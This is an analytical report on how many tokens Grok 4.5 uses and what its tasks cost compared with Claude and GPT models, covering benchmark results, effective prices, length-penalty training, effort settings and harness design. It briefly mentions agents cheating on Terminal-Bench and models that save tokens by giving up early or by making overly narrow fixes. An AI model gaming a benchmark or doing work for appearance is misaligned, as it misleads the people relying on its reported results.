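Cursor's token counts must cover output only. At $6 per million, 19,521 tokens cost 12 cents, so the rest of the $1.51 cost must come from input. Cursor's cost figures include both input and output, because Cursor calculates them from each model's published rates for input, cached input, cache writes and output.

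Cursor isn't a neutral tester, since it helped train Grok 4.5. The model also had an unfair advantage on CursorBench, because an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally ended up in its training data. Cursor disclosed this at launch, said the exact effect was unclear, left CursorBench out of its launch chart, and removed the data for future models. The model may also have used fewer tokens as a result, since an agent that already knows where a function is can skip the steps of searching for it. Cursor doesn't say how many of the tasks involve its own code.

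The results for Opus 4.8 are more useful, because they show how much the effort setting can change a model's token count. At max effort, Opus 4.8 generated 3.7 times as many output tokens as Grok 4.5, close to SpaceXAI's figure of 4.2. At its default setting, high, it generated 1.7 times as many, and at low almost exactly the same number. The setting had much less effect on Grok 4.5, which generated only 19% fewer tokens at low than at high.

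If the setting changed Opus 4.8's output by the same proportions on SWE-Bench Pro, the model would generate about 31,000 tokens per task at high and 18,000 at low. The high figure is twice Grok 4.5's count and might be the source of "roughly 2x", though SpaceXAI hasn't said so. The low figure is only 15% above Grok 4.5's count, at nearly the same score.

These are rough estimates, because the effect of an effort setting varies from test to test. Anthropic measured it for Opus 5 on FrontierBench, a test of difficult science and engineering work on the command line. Going from extra to low cut output tokens by 64%, close to the 66% on CursorBench, but going from extra to high cut them by only 19%, compared with 49% on CursorBench. If the 19% reduction applied to Opus 4.8, it would generate about 2.4 times as many tokens at its default setting as Grok 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Lower effort can also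 lower scores substantially. On FrontierBench, Opus 5 scored 44% at extra and 25% at low.

SpaceXAI's chart might have looked quite different if it had included an OpenAI model. On CursorBench, with all three models at the high setting, Grok 4.5 generated 60% more output tokens than GPT-5.5 and 41% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored higher than both. Sol reached a similar score only at the max setting, where it generated 45% more tokens than Grok 4.5.

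A model that generates little output can still use many tokens in total. Opus 4.8 generated far more output than GPT-5.5 on CursorBench, but Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* reports that it used 34% fewer total tokens than GPT-5.5 on one agent test. Artificial Analysis counted 6.2 million total tokens for GPT-5.5 and 1.9 million for Grok 4.5, so comparing output alone may miss an advantage for Grok 4.5.

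The CursorBench results give little support to the claim of "under half the number of steps". Grok 4.5 took 33 steps per task, less than half of the 72 that Fable 5 took at its max setting. But Opus 4.8 also took 33 at its default setting, and GPT-5.5 took 28 at its high setting. If the stray training data helped Grok 4.5 navigate the code, it would have taken more steps without that data, which would weaken the claim further.

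In the table, Grok 4.5 cost $1.51 and Fable 5 at its max setting cost $17.32, or 11.5 times as much, but Fable 5 also scored almost four points higher. At its high setting, Fable 5 scored about the same as Grok 4.5 and cost $8.77, or 5.8 times as much. The gap might be slightly larger for SpaceXAI's direct customers if Cursor used the cached rate of $0.50 from its own documentation instead of SpaceXAI's $0.30.

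Grok 4.5's price advantage depends on how much the training data raised its score. GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 59.2% at extra high effort for $1.44 per task. If training on Cursor's code accounted for seven or eight of Grok 4.5's 66.7 points, Grok 4.5 would have had no price advantage over Terra at equal quality.

### Is Grok 4.5 17 times cheaper than Opus 4.8?

A widely shared claim that Grok 4.5 is "17 times cheaper" than Opus 4.8 combines SpaceXAI's token counts with the two models' output prices. An output token costs 4.2 times as much on Opus 4.8, and the model generated 4.2 times as many of them on SWE-Bench Pro:

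**$25 / $6 × 4.2 = 17.5**

On that test, the output for one task cost about $0.10 on Grok 4.5 and $1.68 on Opus 4.8 at max effort. These figures exclude input, and SpaceXAI didn't publish input token counts for either model.

For the whole bill to differ by a factor of 17.5, the cost of input would have to differ by the same factor. Fresh input costs 2.5 times as much on Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 would have to use seven times as much of it as Grok 4.5. Cached input cost the same on both models at launch, so Opus 4.8 would have to use 17.5 times as much. If, more realistically, both agents used a million tokens of cached input per task, each bill would rise by 50 cents, to about $0.60 for Grok 4.5 and $2.18 for Opus 4.8, a ratio of 3.7.

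The CursorBench results are close to this. At the max setting, Opus 4.8's output cost $1.79, 15 times as much as Grok 4.5's at $0.12. The whole task cost only 3.8 times as much, because output made up 31% of the Opus 4.8 bill and 8% of the Grok 4.5 bill. At Opus 4.8's default setting, the whole task cost 2.1 times as much as with Grok 4.5. A Cursor customer who switched from that setting to Grok 4.5 would save about 52% on tasks like these, whereas "17 times cheaper" implies 94%. Wheatley's "half the cost" was much closer, although he derived it from the token claim alone.

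## What did independent tests find about tokens and cost per task?

Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, found that a task on Grok 4.5 cost about a third as much as on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across a broad set of tests, and about half as much in coding alone. Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort cost nearly six times as much as Grok 4.5 on the broad tests. Grok 4.5 generated less than half as many output tokens as Opus 4.8, but almost as many as OpenAI's models. Its advantage over OpenAI's models in token use appears only in counts that include input tokens.

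### How Artificial Analysis measures cost

The firm publishes two composite scores, the Intelligence Index for models and the Coding Agent Index for combinations of a model and a harness. For both, it calculates an average cost per task by recording how many tokens of each type a model uses and applying the published pay-per-token prices.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, with version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. At the time, it divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. On its website, Artificial Analysis now describes the figure as an average of each test's cost per task, weighted by the test's share of the index. The published cost per task for Opus 4.8 changed by only two cents between June and late July, so the method probably didn't change in that period.

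Three agent tests made up half of the index in July: GDPval-AA v2 (20%), which covers office work; Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%); and τ³-Bench Banking (14%), which simulates customer service. The other half included exam questions, scientific coding problems and reasoning over long documents. An agent can take up to 250 turns on a GDPval-AA task, while an exam question may need only one request, so the average combines very cheap tasks with expensive ones.

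The Coding Agent Index had three benchmarks in July: DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench v2 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which consists of questions about how a codebase works. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, each agent attempts every task three times, and each benchmark counts equally toward the cost. Most leading models ran in their makers' own harnesses.

Artificial Analysis says in *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* that it adds no special settings to increase cache reuse, because a typical user wouldn't have them. A customer who tunes an agent to reuse the cache more might therefore pay less than these figures.

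Artificial Analysis tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks. But it chooses and runs its own tests, which makes its results more useful here than SpaceXAI's or Cursor's.

### Results on the Intelligence Index

On release day, Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reported that the model cost $0.31 per task. The table compares this with the firm's results for the main rivals. The GPT-5.6 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), published a day later, and those for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 come from its *Opus 5* (2026), published on 24 July.

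| Model and effort | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 60 | – | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 59 | 15,000 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 56 | over 35,000 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 55 | 16,000 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 55 | – | $0.55 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 54 | 14,000 | $0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, max | 53 | – | $1.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 51 | – | $0.21 |

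The token count for Opus 4.8 is inferred from the firm's statement that Grok 4.5 used over 60% fewer tokens. The firm had given a higher cost for Fable 5 in June, $3.25. Opus 4.8 completed some of the Fable 5 tasks, because it takes over when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, so the cost listed for Fable 5 includes some use of Opus 4.8.

Output accounts for only a small part of Grok 4.5's bill. At $6 per million tokens, 14,000 output tokens cost about 8 cents, which leaves about 23 cents for input. That would buy about 113,000 input tokens if none were cached, or about 450,000 if all were cached and billed at the launch rate of $0.50 per million. The input must therefore be between 8 and 32 times the output. Most of it probably comes from the agent tests.

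The same calculation for the rivals shows where Grok 4.5 saved money:

| Model and effort | Output | Input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | $0.08 | $0.23 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | $0.48 | $0.51 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | $0.45 | $0.59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | $0.88 or more | $0.90 or less | $1.78 |

Grok 4.5's output cost about 40 cents less than GPT-5.5's, almost entirely because of its lower price per token. At GPT-5.5's rate of $30 per million tokens, Grok 4.5's output would have cost 42 cents, only 6 cents less than GPT-5.5's. Grok 4.5's output cost about 79 cents less than Opus 4.8's, and two thirds of that difference came from generating fewer tokens.

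The saving on input is harder to explain. Spending on input was 2.2 times as high for GPT-5.5 as for Grok 4.5. Per token, fresh input costs 2.5 times as much on GPT-5.5, and cached input cost the same on both models at launch. GPT-5.5 may therefore have used more input tokens, or a similar number with more of them fresh.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows how much token use can affect cost. In the earlier agent job, with equal token counts, it was slightly cheaper than Grok 4.5. On the Intelligence Index, at max effort, it cost five times as much as Grok 4.5 and scored a point lower. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model took about three times as many agent turns as its predecessor on the firm's office-work tests. Its July price was temporarily discounted. At the standard $3 for input and $15 for output, its cost per task was $2.29, more than Opus 4.8's.

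Terra was also cheaper than Grok 4.5 at launch for the same number of tokens, but it cost 77% more on the index. Luna was still about a third cheaper than Grok 4.5 on the index, although it scored three points lower.

These dollar figures depend on the tasks tested. A later version of the index has harder agent tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* reports that Grok 4.5 cost $1.04 per task on it, more than three times as much as in July, despite the lower cached rate. The model generated 27,000 output tokens per task, which cost 16 cents, so output's share of the total cost fell from 27% to 16%. Sonnet 5 at high effort generated 44,000 output tokens and cost $1.79 per task. Grok 4.5 therefore used 39% fewer output tokens and cost 42% less, while scoring seven points higher. Its advantage is still clear, but much smaller than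 it was over Sonnet 5 at max effort in July.

### Results on the Coding Agent Index

Coding tasks cost far more than the average task on the Intelligence Index. The table adds effective prices to the results Artificial Analysis published on 8 July. The Fable 5 score comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*.

| Model and harness | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Effective price per million tokens |
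|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 76 | 1.9 million | $2.49 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 76 | 6.2 million | $5.07 | $0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 77 | 7.2 million | $11.80 | $1.64 |

The token counts include input. GPT-5.5 ran at extra high effort and Fable 5 at max.

The article gives Grok 4.5's cost as $2.49 in one passage and $2.59 in another. Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build vs. Kimi Code CLI*, from later in July, also gives $2.59, so that may be correct. The calculations here use $2.49, which the article lists directly beside the costs of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Using $2.59 would raise Grok 4.5's cost by 4% and change none of the conclusions.

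Readers have also confused the two indexes. Grok 4.5 cost roughly $0.31 per task on the Intelligence Index and eight times as much on the Coding Agent Index. Osmani, a software engineer, wrote that it tied with GPT-5.5 on the Coding Agent Index at roughly $0.31 per task.

### Did the savings come from tokens or from price?

The difference in cost between two models can be split as follows:

**cost ratio = token ratio × effective price ratio**

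GPT-5.5 cost 2.04 times as much as Grok 4.5. It used 3.26 times as many tokens, at 0.62 times the effective price per token. Fable 5 cost 4.74 times as much as Grok 4.5, with 3.79 times as many tokens at 1.25 times the effective price.

On these figures, Grok 4.5 cost less than GPT-5.5 only because it used fewer tokens. Using 4.3 million fewer tokens saved $3.52 at GPT-5.5's effective price, but Grok 4.5's higher effective price added $0.94. Compared with Fable 5, Grok 4.5 saved $8.69 by using fewer tokens and another $0.62 through its lower effective price.

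GPT-5.5 had the lower effective price even though its list prices are higher for both fresh input and output. The cache could explain this, because a longer agent run brings the average closer to the cached rate, which was $0.50 for both models. To average $0.82, GPT-5.5 must have drawn at least 93% of its tokens from the cache, while Grok 4.5 would have drawn only about half to average $1.31. This suggests that Grok 4.5's runs were shorter or that its cache failed more often.

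The firm's own measurements don't fit this inference. The later July comparison lists a cache hit rate of 93% for Grok 4.5. At that rate, even with 40,000 output tokens (twice as many as on CursorBench), 1.9 million tokens should have cost about $1.37 instead of $2.49.

The same comparison lists 3.6 million tokens per task for Grok 4.5, almost twice the number from 8 July, at nearly the same cost. The new count matches that cost much better, because 3.6 million tokens should cost about $2.39 under the same assumptions.

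But the rivals' token counts doubled too, and those counts can't be right. In August, Artificial Analysis' *CodexとGrok Build*, a Japanese-language version of the results, listed 12.2 million tokens and $4.75 for GPT-5.5. That is $0.39 per million tokens, less than the cheapest rate on GPT-5.5's price list. Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとGrok Build* has the same problem with Fable 5, listing 13.9 million tokens and $11.69. That is $0.84 per million, when even cached input costs $1.00.

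One possible explanation is that the later tables count cached tokens twice, once as input and once as cache. With a 92% cache hit rate, double counting would turn 1.9 million tokens into about 3.6 million. But it wouldn't explain why Grok 4.5 cost so much. That might be due to some very long prompts, which SpaceXAI charges at double rates, or to far more output than the model generated on other tests.

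The uncertainty affects how much of the saving came from using fewer tokens. If the July counts are right, Grok 4.5 used 69% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, which accounts for all of the saving. If the correct counts are 3.6 million for Grok 4.5 and 6.2 million for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 used 42% fewer. GPT-5.5 then used 1.72 times as many tokens at 1.18 times Grok 4.5's effective price of $0.69, so fewer tokens would account for most of the saving but not all of it. Depending on which counts are right, Grok 4.5 used 50% to 74% fewer tokens than Fable 5.

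### GPT-5.6, one day later

Grok 4.5 lost much of its price advantage in coding when OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July. Artificial Analysis reported that Sol scored 80 on the Coding Agent Index, Terra 77 and Luna 75, all at max effort. Sol cost about 40% less than Fable 5, while Terra cost about 60% less than Sol and Luna about 80% less than Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* later gave Sol's cost as $7.08, which would make Terra's about $2.80 and Luna's about $1.40.

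Terra scored one point more than Grok 4.5 and cost about 14% more, while Luna scored one point less and cost over 40% less. OpenAI's price cut on 30 July would have reduced Luna's cost to about 28 cents. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that, for every effort setting of Terra, some setting of Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or scored the same for less.

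OpenAI promoted Sol mainly by comparing it with Anthropic's models. On 29 July, OpenAI claimed that Sol at max effort outperformed Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index "at less than half of the cost". The published results show a smaller saving of 40%, with Sol costing $7.08 and Fable 5 costing $11.80. At launch, OpenAI itself had put the saving at about one third.

On the Intelligence Index, Sol did cost less than half as much as Fable 5, but it scored a point lower. OpenAI may have combined the score from one index with the cost from the other. Grok 4.5 cost about a third as much as Sol at max effort on both indexes.

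### Costs at lower effort settings

Most of the July results compare Grok 4.5 with rivals at or near their highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis' August tables include the lower settings that customers often use. The firm had also made its grading stricter by then. An answer to a question about a codebase now had to meet every criterion to count as correct, and an agent that cheated on Terminal-Bench got no credit for the attempt. Grok 4.5's score fell from 76 to 64 and Luna's from 75 to 57, so the two were no longer close in quality.

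The token counts below are the doubtful ones from the later tables.

| Model and effort | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 67 | 13.9 million | $11.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 65 | 13.2 million | $6.42 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 64 | 3.6 million | $2.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 64 | 8.0 million | $3.85 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 64 | 8.0 million | $3.17 |
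| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 62 | 5.8 million | $2.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 62 | 17.9 million | $7.72 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 61 | 12.2 million | $4.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 60 | 9.6 million | $2.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 58 | 9.2 million | $3.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 57 | 16.0 million | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 55 | 6.9 million | $2.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 55 | 3.2 million | $1.66 |
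| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 49 | 5.2 million | $2.18 |

Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model in the table with a score above 57. It cost 37 cents, or only 13%, less than the next best option, Sol at medium effort, which scored two points lower. It cost 37% less than Sol at high effort, which had the same score as Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 5 at medium effort also matched Grok 4.5's score but cost 30% more.

At their default settings, the older rivals cost much less than in the headline comparisons, but they scored lower. GPT-5.5 at medium effort cost only 21 cents more than Grok 4.5 and scored nine points lower. Opus 4.8 at high effort cost 55% more and scored six points lower. At low effort, Opus 4.8 was slightly cheaper than Grok 4.5 but scored 15 points lower, whereas on SWE-Bench Pro the two probably scored about the same at that setting.

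The August costs don't seem to reflect July's price changes. Luna still cost about as much as at launch, but at its new rates the $1.51 in the table would be about 30 cents. Grok 4.5's cost also seems to use the launch rate for cached input. At SpaceXAI's lower rate, a direct customer would have paid 35 to 66 cents less than $2.44, depending on which token count is right. The lower rates would widen Grok 4.5's lead over Sol at medium effort and put Luna even further ahead on cost.

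### Do other sources agree?

Few other testers have published token counts or costs for Grok 4.5. GitHub tested the model before adding it to Copilot and reported strong results on command-line coding, particularly when the model called several tools at once. Calling tools this way could reduce the number of steps an agent takes, but GitHub gave no figures.

Cursor's results, although not independent, put the models in the same order. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 cost 3.8 times as much as Grok 4.5 on CursorBench and 3.2 times as much on the August version of the Coding Agent Index. For Sol at max effort, the ratios were 3.8 and 2.6. The two benchmarks differ most on Fable 5, which cost 11.5 times as much as Grok 4.5 on CursorBench and 4.8 times as much on the index. The tasks and harnesses differ, and Artificial Analysis let another model finish tasks that Fable 5's safeguards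 had blocked, which may have lowered Fable 5's cost on the index.

*Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026), by the financial data company PitchBook, calculates costs from list prices instead of measuring them. It assumes that every model uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt, with no caching. On these assumptions, an attempt costs $0.19 on Grok 4.5, $0.60 on Opus 4.8 and $0.66 on Sol.

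These figures are still a useful baseline because they show the effect of price alone. In PitchBook's figures, Sol costs 3.5 times as much as Grok 4.5, close to the 3.4 times that Artificial Analysis measured on the Intelligence Index. Opus 4.8 costs 3.1 times as much as Grok 4.5 in PitchBook's figures, but Artificial Analysis measured 5.7 times. This fits the token counts, since Sol generated about as much output as Grok 4.5, while Opus 4.8 generated far more. The match for Sol may be partly luck, because real tasks have a different mix of tokens.

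### How far does "half as many tokens" hold?

The next table shows Grok 4.5's token use as a percentage of each rival's, so SpaceXAI's claim would correspond to about 50%. The CursorBench column compares all models at high effort. The two index columns use each rival's highest tested setting unless the table gives another.

| Rival | Output tokens, Intelligence Index | Output tokens, CursorBench | All tokens, Coding Agent Index | All tokens, lower effort |
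|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 45% | 26% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | under 40% | 58% | 20% | 39% (high) |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 160% | 30% | 52% (medium) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 141% | 27% | 45% (high), 62% (medium) |

Grok 4.5 used about half as many tokens as Anthropic's models, and sometimes less than half. The smallest reduction was on CursorBench, where Grok 4.5 used 42% fewer output tokens than Opus 4.8 at its default setting.

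Against OpenAI's models, the claim is wrong for output tokens, since Grok 4.5 generated about as many as they did on the Intelligence Index and considerably more on CursorBench. For total tokens, the claim is right when OpenAI's models run at their highest settings and roughly right for GPT-5.5 at its default setting.

The percentages for all tokens come from the August tables and could be too low. They would nearly double if those tables count cached tokens twice for the other models but not for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 would then still use about half as many tokens as Fable 5 and 40% as many as Opus 4.8 at max effort. But it would use about as many as GPT-5.5 and slightly more than Sol, both at medium effort.

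## Why would one model need fewer tokens than another?

Grok 4.5 used about half as many tokens as Anthropic's models partly because Anthropic's models cut text into smaller pieces. A typical coding request becomes about 45% more tokens on Claude Opus 4.8 than on Grok 4.5, and the gap ranges from about 31% for a web page to 67% for Chinese prose. The rest of the difference must come from the number of steps an agent takes, how long the model reasons, and how much text the harness sends. SpaceXAI says it trained Grok 4.5 to get more out of each token, but it hasn't explained how or measured how many tokens the training saved.

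### The number of steps

The harness resends the whole conversation with every request, so doubling the number of steps more than doubles the input. In the earlier example, the agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, so 60 steps use 4.14 million input tokens and 30 steps use 1.17 million. Halving the steps therefore cuts input by a factor of about 3.5. The factor would be close to 2 for an agent with a long opening prompt that adds little at each step, and close to 4 for a very long run. With perfect caching, at Grok 4.5's reduced prices, halving the steps lowers the bill from $1.64 to $0.56, a factor of 2.9.

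These figures assume that the agent skips half of the work. If it instead did the same work in larger steps, for example by opening several files in one request, each step would add 4,000 tokens, and 30 steps would use 2.04 million input tokens and cost $1.01. So even if Grok 4.5 takes half as many steps as its rivals, its input could be anywhere from half of theirs to less than a third.

Input also makes up most of the tokens in everyday use. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues examined 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at the software company JetBrains and found that the median call sends about 400 times as many tokens as it receives. Caching makes repeated input cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of tokens, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out.

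A tool call can therefore be expensive even if it returns almost nothing. When an agent on Grok 4.5 has 100,000 tokens of cached context, resending that context for a search that returns two lines costs 3 cents, as much as 5,000 output tokens. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared agent sessions with similar amounts of context and found that those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much.

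Some models do less unnecessary work than others to complete the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models in the same harness on 500 coding tasks. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked about the same by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved, so harder problems alone don't explain the differences. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and edited fewer files. In the models that used more tokens, around half of the file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

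The models also differed in how long they persisted with tasks that none of them could solve. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on these than on tasks that all eight models solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. A model can therefore use fewer tokens by giving up sooner on tasks it can't solve, even if it is no better at the work.

Agents spend much of their time finding things. In the benchmark runs that Park and colleagues studied, file searches took about 43% of the steps and 28% of the cost. When they gave agents a collection of documents in a single folder with descriptive names, the agents needed 3 to 6 search steps per run. With random names and deeply nested folders, the agents needed 7 to 16.

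Grok 4.5 may have learned to search more efficiently from Cursor's records of developers at work, which show where programmers look. There is no direct evidence of this, and on Cursor's own test Grok 4.5 took no fewer steps than Opus 4.8 at its default setting.

### Training a model to reason less

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If only correctness counts, the model has no reason to be brief. The simplest remedy is to deduct something for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version of the formula:

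**reward for a correct answer = 1 − γ × number of tokens**

A wrong answer gets no reward. The developer chooses γ, a small number that sets how much each token reduces the reward for a correct answer. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.8 with 2,000 tokens and 0.4 with 6,000, so the model learns to give shorter answers. But a hard problem may need 6,000 tokens, and according to the paper, simply combining the goals of correctness and brevity often makes a model perform worse.

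*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with one billion parameters, and deducted 0.005 per token from the score of every answer, right or wrong. After 50 training steps, its average answer to a set of school math problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

The training still raised the average reward, from 0.15 (0.54 for accuracy minus 0.39 for length) to 0.21 (0.36 minus 0.15), because the length deduction fell by more than accuracy did. With a penalty this heavy, the result is little evidence of what a large company would do, but it shows why a falling token count isn't proof of better reasoning.

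More selective methods can avoid the loss. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of reaching the correct answer, then puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter on average, and accuracy improved by 5.7%.

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, from 2025, gives an example of shorter reasoning. The problem asks for the largest yield among six apple trees whose yields form an arithmetic sequence and total 990, with the largest twice the smallest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 268 reasoning tokens on average to find the answer, 220, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104. The OpenAI model reasoned in clipped phrases with hardly any formatting and rechecked its result far less often than DeepSeek's did. Nous Research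 also thought that Grok 4, an earlier model from Musk's company, had probably been optimized somewhat for short reasoning in math.

For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI says only that it scaled up reinforcement learning "with a strong focus on per-token intelligence". It doesn't define this phrase or mention a length penalty. The training covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step technical work, graded automatically and by other models. Single attempts could run for many hours, so SpaceXAI wasn't simply teaching the model to finish quickly.

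Cursor says that for these tasks, engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment in which the model would practice. The aim was to teach the model to investigate, use tools, recover from mistakes and verify its results. Learning to recover from mistakes could save tokens by preventing long detours, but learning to verify results could increase token use. Neither company has published a comparison with and without any part of this training, so its effect on the token count is unknown.

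OpenAI is more explicit about GPT-5.6. It says it optimized for both task success and efficiency, so that the model would take "a more direct path through a task". It doesn't give measurements of the effect either. If both companies trained for efficiency, that would fit the finding that Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol generate similar amounts of output.

By contrast, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7, the predecessor of Opus 4.8, thinks more than Opus 4.6 at the higher effort levels, especially late in agent runs. According to the company, this makes the model more reliable on hard problems but also makes it produce more output tokens.

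Users sometimes notice drawbacks when a model uses fewer tokens. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports one engineer's complaint that GPT-5.5 was too cautious about changing code. This saved tokens but made the results less correct, and the words "narrow fix" in its output became a signal to check the work again. This is only one team's impression of a rival model, but a benchmark that counts tokens wouldn't reveal the problem unless its tests caught the missing changes.

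### Reasoning effort

A customer can change how much a model reasons without any new training. In Cursor's results for Opus 4.8, reported earlier, the returns diminished quickly. Going from low effort to high raised the score by 4.9 points and added about 13,900 output tokens per task, or 2,800 tokens per point. Going from high to max raised it by another 4.3 points but added about 37,900 tokens, or 8,800 per point. Each added point cost 23 cents in the first step and 61 cents in the second.

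The effort setting also affects input tokens, because models tend to take more steps at higher effort. Opus 4.8 took 27 steps per task at low effort and 44 at max. For the example agent above, 44 steps would use 2.4 times as many input tokens as 27.

Grok 4.5's range is much narrower. Going from low to high effort, it gained 3.2 points while using 3,700 more output tokens and two more steps. It may have learned to reason in few tokens at every setting, or its effort control may have little effect. Either way, comparisons at each model's highest setting, such as SpaceXAI's chart with Opus 4.8, compare a model whose maximum token use is modest with one whose maximum is very high.

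A model that reasons more doesn't always use more tokens in total, because it may reason instead of calling a tool. Kan and colleagues noticed that Opus 4.7 reasoned more than Opus 4.6 and made fewer tool calls by default. Another 1,000 reasoning tokens on Opus 4.7 costs 2.5 cents, while another request with 68,000 tokens of cached context costs 3.4 cents, not counting what the tool returns. Longer reasoning can therefore be cheaper late in a job, provided the model doesn't need the information it didn't look up. The SemiAnalysis team generally disliked the change, and its users raised the effort setting to make the model gather more context.

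The effect of reasoning on a model's score can also depend on the harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, turned off reasoning in one small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 45 hard coding tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode, which are full-featured. With only 45 tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance.

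### The harness

Harness developers try to keep useless text out of the conversation. Codex cuts the output of any tool to 10,000 tokens unless the model asks for a different limit. Suppose a test produces a 40,000-token log at step 5 of a 30-step job. Without the limit, the harness would send the whole log in each of the 25 remaining requests, for a total of a million input tokens. With the limit, the total would be 250,000.

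Codex also loads descriptions of additional tools only when the model needs them, and it never changes earlier parts of the conversation, so they stay in the cache.

Grok Build has similar features. According to SpaceXAI's *Changelog* (2026), it shortens large results from connected tools and saves the full text to disk, where the model can look up the parts it needs. One update kept the start of the prompt identical when a user resumes a session, which preserves the cache. Another made Grok Build reuse the cached text when it summarizes a long conversation. Grok Build also stops an agent that keeps repeating an identical tool call. The changelog mentions a tool search, so Grok Build probably also loads some tools only when they are needed.

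Some updates can increase token use. Grok Build used to cut off any line of a file after 2,000 characters, but it now returns long lines in full, which can add a lot of text when a file has all its data on a single line. SpaceXAI published the source code on 15 July (*Grok Build is Now Open Source*, 2026), so anyone can check how the program assembles what it sends.

Claude Code shortens long conversations automatically, but it starts with a large prompt. Liu and Han counted 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, against 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 30 steps, that difference alone adds 474,000 input tokens. (Park and colleagues counted 12,800 in a different version of Claude Code, using a GPT tokenizer, and 11,400 in Codex.)

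A larger prompt doesn't seem to improve results much. Park and colleagues ran recent GPT and Claude models, and one open model, on 100 coding tasks. Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much as two very simple harnesses but solved about as many tasks. Many of the extra instructions are about the user's experience, such as how to present data in a terminal.

It is hard to predict which harness will use the fewest tokens with a given model. When Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 8%. Mini-SWE-agent had the smallest prompt but used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

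*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between harnesses running the same model, with fairly similar success rates. The difference came from the amount of text per step rather than the number of steps, although the harnesses may also have counted tokens differently.

The choice of harness can change how two models compare on token use. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the coding test SpaceXAI used, Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 needed 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness tested. GLM-5.3 therefore used about 2.7 times as many tokens per solved task as Kimi K3 in Pi, but only about 1.4 times as many in mini-SWE-agent.

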